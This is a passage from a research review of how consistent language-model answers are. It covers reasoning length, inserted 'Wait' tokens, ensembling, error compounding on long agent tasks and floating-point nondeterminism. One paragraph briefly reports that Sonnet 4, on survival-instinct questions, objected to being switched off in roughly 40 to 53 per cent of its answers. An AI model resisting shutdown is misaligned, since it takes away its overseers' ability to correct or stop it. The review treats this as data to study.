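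*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) gives further evidence of selection. It sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired attempts that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. For one small Qwen3 model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 across ordinary attempts, but the relationship almost disappeared within the pairs. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer attempts at a set of mathematics problems were only half a percentage point less accurate than the shorter ones. The pairs leave out attempts that became long because the model changed its plan, and much of the variation in answers may come from those attempts.

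Most of these results concern accuracy, which can change without any change in consistency. On questions about a model's survival instinct, Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60 per cent of its answers with little reasoning and in 47 per cent with the most. The lower figure could mean that it wavered on every question, or that it always accepted on 47 per cent of the questions and always objected on the rest. Gema and colleagues say that models' approaches to the logic puzzles varied widely, but they base this on reading the shortest and longest traces, not on a measure of variance.

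### Adding "Wait" to the trace

A more forceful way to lengthen reasoning is to stop the model from finishing. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this with three small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. When a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model carried on. They repeated this several times on each problem.

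On school-level mathematics problems, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and got 82.2 per cent right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3 per cent at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000. The researchers measured variation by sampling several answers after each "Wait" and calculating their entropy. The table shows the same model's results on a harder set of problems, MATH-500.

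| Average reasoning tokens | Entropy of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,657 (no "Wait" added) | 0.02 | 83.2% |
| 4,983 | 0.12 | about 84.7% |
| 16,109 | 3.0 | 78.3% |

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple model. Answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve with variance σ². The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, with variance τ², whose peak is a distance d from the average answer. The average reward is

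(1 / √(2π(σ² + τ²))) × e^(−d² / (2(σ² + τ²)))

If the average answer is far from the peak, spreading the answers out makes some of them land near it, so the average reward rises. Too much spread makes most of them miss the peak, and the average reward falls. The average reward is highest when the variance is d² − τ². With d = 3 and τ = 1, it is 0.004 at zero variance, 0.081 at the best variance of 8, and 0.038 at a variance of 99. On this view, the early gain in accuracy is an illusion, because the model's average answer is no better than before.

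That is hard to reconcile with the gain on the school-level problems. Suppose a model always solves 82 problems out of 100 and always fails the other 18. If extra reasoning randomly changed a tenth of its answers, the model would lose about 8 right answers and gain at most 2. More varied answers help only where the usual answer is wrong, and this model was usually right. The extra reasoning probably corrected some mistakes. One could check this by testing whether the most common answer was right on more problems after the first "Wait".

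The entropy figures also measure something different from outcome variance. Ghosal and colleagues resampled the answer from one finished trace, whereas outcome variance compares attempts that each have their own trace. Suppose half of a model's traces always lead to A and half always lead to B. Each trace has zero entropy, but separate attempts often disagree. If adding "Wait" makes every trace equally likely to lead to A or B, the entropy of each trace rises to the maximum for two answers. Separate attempts still give A half the time and B half the time, so outcome variance hasn't changed.

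The largest entropies are also too high to reflect only different answers. With 78.3 per cent of answers right, the wrong answers would have to be spread evenly over at least 1,300 values per problem to give an average entropy of 3.0, even if entropy was measured in bits, the unit that gives the lower figure. The measure may have counted different wordings of the same answer. Entropy clearly rose, but we can't tell from these numbers how much more often the model's answers changed.

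Adding "Wait" lengthens a trace, but it also hints that the model has made a mistake. In one example, the model correctly worked out a profit of $70,000 from renovating a house, but after enough insertions it answered −$10,000. Hägele and colleagues point out that such insertions may not resemble natural overthinking. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged.

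In another version of the experiment, Ghosal and colleagues cut each trace off at an exact number of tokens. In one example, the model correctly simplifies √242 to 11√2 within 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, the trace stops partway through a factorisation, just after "242 = 2 \*", and the model answers 2. The cut seems more likely than the length to have caused that error.

### Estimating the effect of each extra token

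An analyst can use a budget experiment to estimate how much variance changes with length, by dividing the change in variance between two budgets by the change in average length. Statisticians call the budget an instrumental variable because it is a tool for changing length, the variable whose effect they want to study.

The table gives an invented example in which every question behaves the same way. The model attempts each one many times under both budgets.

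| Budget | Attempts | Average tokens | Success rate | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Shorter half | 3,000 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Low | Longer half | 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Low | All | 4,000 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| High | Shorter half | 7,000 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| High | Longer half | 11,000 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| High | All | 9,000 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The instrumental-variable estimate uses only the two rows for all attempts:

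(0.16 − 0.21) / (9,000 − 4,000) = −0.00001 per token

That is a fall of 0.01 for every 1,000 extra tokens. Comparing the halves within each budget instead shows a rise of 0.04 per 1,000 tokens under the low budget and 0.03 under the high one. If the budget affects answers only by changing length, the negative estimate is the causal effect of length, and the positive ones come from whatever made some attempts run long.

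The calculation uses variances for groups of attempts, because a single attempt has no variance. An experimenter would want about 30 attempts at every question under each budget, with the same example questions in the prompt and the same sampling settings.

The budget must also substantially change how long the model reasons, and often it doesn't. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to reason for a target number of tokens. The model used 433 tokens when the target was 256, and 735 when the target was 1,024. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing two models' effort settings hardly affected the length of their traces on arithmetic problems. For this reason, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measures how many tokens a model used instead of relying on the number requested.

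If the budget changes reasoning length on only some questions, the estimate applies only to those questions. For example, a budget that lengthens reasoning about logic but not arithmetic can't show how length affects answers to arithmetic questions. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), a paper on software that looks for instrumental variables, gives the general rule that the estimate applies only to cases in which the instrument changes the treatment.

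### When a budget changes more than length

The most doubtful assumption is that a budget affects variance only by changing the length of the trace. Suppose that, in the invented example, the high budget also switches on an instruction to check the answer, and that this instruction would have lowered variance by 0.03 without lengthening the trace. Then length accounts for only 0.02 of the fall, or 0.004 per 1,000 tokens, and the estimate is two and a half times the correct value.

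The error grows when the budget has little effect on length. Qwen3-8B used only 302 more tokens when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024. If length had no effect on variance but the request lowered it by 0.03 in some other way, dividing that drop by 302 tokens would make length appear to reduce variance by about 0.1 per 1,000 tokens.

Some settings change more than the length of a model's reasoning. In *HireWatch* (2026), which tests whether models follow US employment law, turning on reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also raised its temperature from 0 to 1. A higher temperature alone makes answers more random, so comparing reasoning on and off would be useless for studying variance. Comparing low and high effort avoids this problem, and the average length of Sonnet's reasoning roughly tripled between the two, from 908 to 2,954 characters.

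*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that changing the effort level of gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI, also changes the instructions in the prompt. It therefore bases its conclusions about the amount of reasoning on caps, which cut a trace off at a set number of tokens, and on natural differences in trace length. Caps don't change the prompt, but they force the model to answer from unfinished work. *It's Not That Simple* concluded that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in simple experiments of this kind came from caps making the short attempts worse.

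Researchers could test whether a reasoning budget affects variance only through length. They could lengthen reasoning in two ways, such as an effort setting and a request for a certain number of tokens, and check that both change variance by about the same amount per added token. They could also look at questions where the budget doesn't change length, since any change in variance there must have another cause.

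The experiments so far suggest that the first test would fail. Effort settings slightly lowered error-incoherence for the OpenAI models, while adding "Wait" made the small models' answers more scattered. The models, tasks and measures all differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. In a second experiment, which gives more direct evidence, Wang and Reid rewrote traces in shorter and longer versions containing the same calculations. The longer versions typically raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. The benefit grew when the researchers hid all the numbers, but filler text of the same length gave no benefit. If accuracy depends this much on what the extra tokens contain, length may not have a single effect on variance either.

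### Averaging several attempts

Extra computation reduces variance most reliably when it is used to average separate attempts. To measure this, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, recorded as probabilities for the four options. They averaged the probabilities from several attempts into one combined answer, called an ensemble, and compared ten ensembles that shared no attempts, so each could contain up to 32.

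If separate attempts have a variance of V, the average of E independent attempts has a variance of V/E. Their random errors partly cancel, but a mistake they all share remains, so the squared bias, B, stays the same. Error-incoherence is therefore

(V/E) / (B + V/E) = V / (V + E × B)

With a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.60 for single attempts, 0.27 for ensembles of four and 0.04 for ensembles of 32. The results for o4-mini followed this rule under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, bias also fell slightly, because the researchers add a tiny number to every probability.

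Majority voting makes a model's answers more consistent, but not always more accurate. If a model gets a two-option question right in 60 per cent of attempts, a vote among 31 attempts will be right about 87 per cent of the time. If its success rate is 40 per cent, the vote will be right only about 13 per cent of the time, so voting turns much of the variance into bias. Ghosal and colleagues compared voting with repeatedly adding "Wait". With about 16,000 tokens per school-level problem, voting raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points over a normal attempt, while adding "Wait" lowered it by about 12.

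Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger reasoning budgets may reduce error-incoherence in a similar way. A model that solves a problem twice within one trace and compares the results has, in effect, made a small ensemble. But its second solution isn't independent, because the model has already read the first. If E solutions each have a variance of V and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of

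V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/E)

Four independent solutions would cut the variance by 75 per cent. If the solutions had a correlation of 0.8, four would cut it by only 15 per cent, and adding more could never cut it by more than 20 per cent. Highly correlated checks would therefore be consistent with the small effect of budgets on GPQA.

Some evidence supports both parts of this explanation. Wang and Reid examined the additional text in longer attempts and found that the models that benefited from length had done more checking when the longer attempt was right and the shorter one wrong. Restating and elaborating made no difference. Hägele and colleagues cite research in which removing failed lines of reasoning from a trace improved accuracy, which suggests that models correct themselves poorly after writing a mistake.

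For agents, checking within a trace may often be the only option. Hägele and colleagues note that ensembling is impractical when a model acts in the world, because it usually can't return to the starting point and try again. For example, an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

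## Lengthening the task while each step stays equally hard

A reasoning budget changes how much a model writes about a question. Researchers can also lengthen the task itself by adding more steps of the same kind. Each step stays about equally hard, but the results still need careful interpretation because variance changes with the number of steps, even if the model is equally reliable at every step.

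### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Its chance of completing n steps correctly is then 0.99ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that two wrong attempts never give the same answer.

| Steps | Success rate | Variance of the pass-or-fail score | Chance that two attempts disagree |
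|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05 | nearly 100% |

The variance of the score rises until about 69 steps and then falls, even though the model's consistency at each step stays the same. A study comparing 10 steps with 69 would find that longer tasks increase variance, and a study comparing 69 with 300 would find the opposite. The answers keep getting more varied even after the score's variance starts to fall, because a longer task can go wrong in more ways.

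On a pass-or-fail score, error-incoherence equals the success rate when all the tasks are alike, so here it falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.05. If the model always fails 5 per cent of the tasks at every length, error-incoherence instead rises and then falls, with values of 0.16 at one step, 0.58 at 10, 0.45 at 69 and 0.05 at 300. Compounding could therefore produce part of the rise in "Hot Mess", even if models were equally reliable at each step of long and short tasks.

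### The half-life of an AI agent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

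A constant hazard rate also implies that the tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time are 0.32 times as long as those it completes 50 per cent of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. People fit the rule less well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would predict about 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but they achieved more than 20 per cent. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the graph may have combined people of different abilities.

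Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve gives the success rate on a task of length t as

e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k shows how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

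A mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard rate stays constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 320 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 73 per cent of 20-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, it would succeed on 28 per cent of 80-minute tasks, but with this mixture it succeeds on 45 per cent. The hazard rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the fitted curves can't rule out a constant hazard rate within each task, or even a rising one.

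Repeated attempts can help show whether the hazard rate changes within tasks. In the example, two attempts at the same 20-minute task both succeed 58 per cent of the time, which is also the success rate for one attempt at a 40-minute task. Zhao showed that this match at double the length holds for any mixture of constant hazard rates, provided that attempts are independent and the mixture is the same at every length. The matching task would be more than twice as long if the hazard rate fell within tasks, and less than twice as long if it rose.

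Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model for which the matching task was clearly more than twice as long. For the five strongest models in an older set of results, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the matching task was clearly less than twice as long, which suggests a rising hazard rate. The evidence was weaker in a newer set. When Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise in the hazard rate.

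An apparent rise could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. This can't be tested with METR's data because each task appears at only one length. Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that can be any length. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. The model has all the knowledge it needs and doesn't have to plan, so the task tests only whether it can carry out the steps.

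The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models without letting them reason. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step wouldn't have made a mistake in more than half of its runs until turn 69.

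Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy at each turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. One early mistake therefore didn't make every later turn count as wrong, but accuracy still fell as the task went on. The trends were similar at temperature zero, so random token sampling wasn't the main cause.

The steps weren't quite equally hard, because the total tends to drift away from zero. Its size is typically around 57 after one turn and around 570 after 100, so later additions involve longer numbers. But models were almost perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of numbers when each skill was tested separately. Accuracy slowly declined when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and was lower when they also had to look up the numbers. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track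 of the total while doing something else.

Because each run used different numbers, the results measure how often a model fails at this kind of task, not how much its answers would vary over repeated attempts at one problem.

### Whether mistakes cause more mistakes

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and controlled how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, the models they tested first were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as they added more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning.

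The larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3 model) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate when it contained errors. Because the researchers chose the errors, the difference can't be due to some problems being harder than others.

Self-conditioning affects a run only after the model's first mistake, because until then its history contains no mistakes. It therefore can't explain why so few runs were free of mistakes. But it should make repeated attempts at the same problem differ more, because a model that makes a mistake early in one attempt would tend to make more in that attempt, while it could stay correct in another.

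Letting the Qwen3 models reason removed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training that rewards right answers makes a model less inclined to continue a pattern of errors, or because the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

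For a model that didn't reason, hiding all but the most recent turns improved performance. This works because the model needs only the last total, but many tasks depend on information from much earlier. Asking models to recheck their work was less successful. Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

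In another experiment, models received a long list of words at once and had to give the final total. Without step-by-step reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. The table shows the longest list that four reasoning models could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The last column shows the error rate that the compounding formula implies if mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected.

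| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may handle longer lists. GPT-5's result already shows that a model can answer reliably on a task with thousands of easy steps.

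A later study suggests that steps can become harder even when the instructions stay the same. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on a task with three parts: recognising records that had appeared before, processing the current record and keeping a count. Mistakes in recognising repeated records became more common as the task went on, because models had to remember records from further back and because they mistook new records for old ones. When the distance to the earlier record was the same, they did no worse later in the task.

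The models made no mistakes in the count until Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, and then they miscounted in every run. The irrelevant text had much less effect on how they processed the current record. An experiment that lengthens a task by adding filler may therefore test how well a model handles distraction as well as length.

### Small models that imitate an optimizer

In one experiment in "Hot Mess", every step is of the same kind and the researchers choose how many steps there are. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to imitate steepest descent, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl that curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. Each step moves 0.005 in the direction in which the function falls fastest.

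The researchers generated 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps and wrote each position and move as a string of digits. They then trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next move from the current position. To test a model, they started it from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps from each. After every step, the software added the model's move to its position and gave the model the new position. The model could recover from a bad move, because a good move from the wrong place would still head towards the minimum.

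Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps for all the models. Larger models got closer to the minimum, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

"Variance" has a different meaning in this experiment. The researchers used greedy decoding, so a model's repeated attempts from the same point all follow the same path, apart from any rounding error. The reported variance must therefore come from the 4,096 different starting points, and it measures how much a model's final position depends on where it began.

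By this measure, error-incoherence can rise even for a perfect optimizer. The table shows two runs of such an optimizer on a line with its minimum at 0, one starting from 1 and the other from 3. In each run, the optimizer moves 0.005 towards the minimum at every step until it gets there.

| Steps | Positions | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
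| 180 | 0.1 and 2.1 | 1.21 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Error-incoherence more than doubles even though the model makes no mistakes. It rises because the average position approaches the minimum faster than the two positions approach each other. If the starting points were −1 and 1, the average would be at the minimum from the beginning and error-incoherence would start at 1. The result therefore depends on where the researchers place the starting points as well as on how the model behaves.

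The results for model size need similar caution. Because the procedure always moves the same distance, it usually can't settle exactly on the minimum and steps back and forth across it. A model that imitated it perfectly could therefore finish at points scattered closely around the minimum. The average of those points would be almost exactly right, so nearly all of the model's small error would count as variance. A weak model that got stuck at the same wrong point from every start would have an error-incoherence of zero. Hägele and colleagues did find that the smaller models eventually stopped making progress, which reduced those models' variance.

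Calculating the original procedure's bias and variance from the same starting points would help explain the models' rising curves. If the procedure's error-incoherence also rises with the number of steps, the models may just be imitating it well. Any variance they add would show that they reach the minimum less reliably from some starting points than from others. That would be a real weakness, but a model that fails from the same starting points every time is making a repeatable mistake.

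### Long tasks made of easy questions

Running totals and simple functions have little in common with the science questions in GPQA. Researchers could create long but easy tasks that are more like ordinary questions by combining several easy ones. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this to create training data in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*. Some of their items had several easy parts, and others joined two unrelated problems, such as how quickly 48 blacksmiths could shoe 60 horses and how many hot dogs would be left over after packing 25,197,624 of them in groups of four.

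Shen and colleagues asked whether the length or the difficulty of training problems matters more, but their method could also help test consistency. A researcher could choose an easy question with one defensible answer, then give it to a model 30 times by itself and 30 times as the last of ten questions. If the answers varied more when it came last, its difficulty and solution space could not be the reason, because the question would be the same.

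The researcher would need to score each question separately. Scoring the whole set as a single pass or fail would raise the variance because errors would compound, even if the model answered each question just as reliably.

Existing questions with known answers would be safer than newly written ones. In one of their examples, Shen and colleagues ask for the largest area of a convex pentagon whose side lengths multiply to 1, with one side no longer than 2. There is no largest area, because two sides can grow without limit while two others shrink. A model's answers to that question could vary regardless of the task's length.

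If answers to a sound question varied more at the end of a set, the researcher could investigate why by supplying correct worked solutions to the first nine questions, about as long as the model's own. If the extra variation then disappeared, the model's earlier mistakes would be a more likely cause than the amount of text before the last question.

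## Finding the variation caused by rounding error

Even under greedy decoding, rounding error can change a model's answer from one attempt to the next. To measure how much of the variation between ordinary attempts comes from rounding, researchers can run the model normally, then run a deterministic version that always does the arithmetic the same way, and compare the results.

### How the order of additions changes a token

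Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits after each addition and has to add 12.3, 0.04 and 0.04. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 12.34, which it rounds to 12.3. Adding the second 0.04 gives 12.34 again, which it rounds to a total of 12.3. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08 and then 12.38, which it rounds to 12.4.

A language model bases each token's probability on a score, called a logit, which it calculates by adding up many numbers. The token with the highest logit is the most likely. The table shows two invented tokens whose logits are each the sum of only three numbers.

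| Token | Numbers to add | Exact total | Left to right | Small numbers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.3, 0.04, 0.04 | 12.38 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| B | 12.4, −0.04, −0.04 | 12.32 | 12.4 | 12.3 |

Under greedy decoding, the software picks B if it adds from left to right and A if it starts with the small numbers.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the order of addition changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can calculate whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial totals. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or predict.

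When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit, but changing the batch size changed them. A common explanation for the variation had been that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. The lab points out that the calculations for generating text rarely work like this.

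The lab also asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so a different token doesn't necessarily mean a different answer.

### Why longer traces diverge more often

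Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so later tokens can differ without any further rounding error. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then in batches of changing size. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

There are more chances for that first difference in a longer trace. If rounding changes 1 token in 10,000, the share of traces that have diverged by token n is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent by 1,000 tokens and 63 per cent by 10,000. Errors compound in the same way in a task with many steps.

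Measured flip rates vary widely around that invented one, and a rate measured on one kind of text can't be assumed for another. The *LLM-42* software checks each token against a reference calculation with a fixed order of additions. When it finds a mismatch, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there, so its corrections count only new flips, not the differences that follow from them. On 4,096 requests from ordinary conversations, it made 96 corrections, or about 1 for every 10,000 tokens. On the same number of requests containing long scientific papers, it made 3,351, or about 41 for every 10,000 tokens. At that rate, 98 per cent of traces would diverge within 1,000 tokens. One set of artificial prompts needed no corrections.

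### Changing the hardware and the batch size

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*), Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much these differences affect test results. They used greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated this in three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps far more.

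The table shows the results for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models. Each cell gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, followed by the average standard deviation of output length, in tokens.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 / 9,190 | 5.7 / 5,990 | 0 / 0 |
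| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 / 9,349 | 6.0 / 7,822 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 / 211 | 0 / 48 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 / 119 | 1.3 / 50 | 0 / 0 |

If a model had a 50 per cent chance of solving each of the 30 problems, luck would give its accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. Rounding error alone gave the first model about that much spread. The model's standard deviation was only 1.0 point on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where random changes average out more.

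The differences in length are harder to compare. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, so the limit kept the other models' lengths close together. The reasoning models' figures may also depend on a few very long attempts. If ten attempts at a problem took 8,000 tokens each and two more ran to the limit, the standard deviation would be about 9,600 tokens.

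In BF16, both kinds of model usually diverged early, but the reasoning models still had much more text to write. Having more chances for a flip therefore doesn't fully explain why they varied more. On MATH-500, the 12 texts from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first diverged after an average of 65 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write a long trace, diverged on 90 per cent of the problems, after an average of 104 tokens. In FP32, where flips were rare, the number of chances probably mattered more. The two reasoning models diverged on 24 and 30 per cent of the hardest coding problems, compared with 0 and 7 per cent for the other two models.

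Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence from this paper as an example of the mistaken explanation about unpredictable GPU cores. The criticism doesn't affect the measurements, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the hardware and batch size.

### Changing only the number format

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU. Their main model, TinyLlama, has only 1.1 billion parameters. They gave it 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks and let it write up to 256 tokens per prompt. The two formats produced different texts for 59 per cent of the school mathematics problems, and for 64 and 70 per cent of those in two coding benchmarks.

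They made two checks to rule out the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, as the cause of the variation. First, they switched the software's settings for deterministic kernels on and off. Each format gave exactly the same text every time, so the kernels weren't behaving randomly. Second, they kept the model's parameters in BF16 but did the calculations in FP32. The results matched ordinary BF16 on 42 per cent of prompts, close to the 41 per cent agreement between BF16 and FP16. This check is less convincing because switching to FP32 changed the kernels as well as the precision. The checks therefore don't rule out a fixed difference between the kernels for each format.

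The study's evidence about near-ties is stronger. In 30 of the 59 mathematics texts that diverged, the two leading tokens had identical BF16 logits at the point of divergence. For the prompts on which the formats agreed, the median gap between the two leading logits was 5.9, which makes the first token about 365 times as likely as the second. The rounding error accumulated inside the model was about the same size in both groups, but the two leading tokens were much closer in the texts that diverged.

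These changes can be invisible in a benchmark score. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 out of 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved nine problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. On coding problems, the same model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26 per cent of the problems, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 98 per cent.

Du and colleagues also found that reasoning models had near-ties 1.7 times as often as ordinary models of the same size. Long traces may therefore diverge more both because they have more tokens and because a larger share of those tokens are near-ties.

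These results are limited as evidence about answers because the main model, TinyLlama, is small. In a larger sample, it solved only about 2 per cent of the school mathematics problems, so its right-or-wrong score had little room to change. The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test random sampling.

### Inference that always gives the same result

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test that took 26 seconds with the ordinary software took 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version.

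Two widely used programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, soon added similar modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, which builds on the lab's kernels. Gond and colleagues found that this mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second than ordinary SGLang in their main tests.

These modes still don't work for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them in four situations that arise on a real server:

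- The batch contains different requests.
- The software splits a long prompt into pieces of different sizes.
- The software recalculates a text all at once after generating it token by token.
- The software reuses earlier calculations for a prompt that starts the same way.

The tests covered two versions of each program's deterministic mode. For Llama3.1-8B, three of the four versions gave exactly the same logits in all 784 comparisons. For Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every situation. When only the batch changed, between 193 and 256 of 296 comparisons matched. A tiny mismatch in the logits usually doesn't change the token, but a researcher can't assume that a mode labelled deterministic will be deterministic for a particular model.

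Qin and colleagues built their own system, also called Vosti, and used software to prove that its results don't depend on these conditions, given certain assumptions about the hardware and other tools. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Researchers without a suitable deterministic mode can use FP32, which is simpler. It takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16, and Yuan and colleagues still saw occasional differences with it. Both methods require control over the software, so they are practical for an open model such as Qwen3 but not for a commercial model available only through a company's servers.

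### Separating rounding error from random sampling

Most studies of inconsistency sample tokens at random, so a test for rounding error also has to control the random draws. Software generates these draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed should give the same draws. Gond and colleagues note that ordinary sampling functions may give different draws from the same seed when batches change, and that SGLang added a function that keeps them the same.

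Using the same seed doesn't remove the effect of rounding. Yuan and colleagues found that in BF16 the probability of the leading token typically varied by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points between set-ups. Suppose the probability of token A is 60.0 per cent on one run and 60.4 per cent on the next, and the software picks A if a random number between 0 and 100 is below that value. If the seed produces 60.2 on both runs, only the second run picks A.

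*DiFR* (2025) uses shared seeds to check whether a company is running a model as it claims. It scores each token by how far it departs from the token a reference run would have drawn with the same seed. Large departures suggest a wrong setting, not just rounding error. Researchers should also rule out wrong settings before attributing varied answers to rounding error.

To measure how much rounding error varies the answers to a question, a researcher could choose 30 seeds and make several attempts with each, first with deterministic inference and then with ordinary inference under changing batch sizes. The deterministic attempts with a given seed should be identical. If they are, the control works, and any variation between ordinary attempts with the same seed comes from rounding error.

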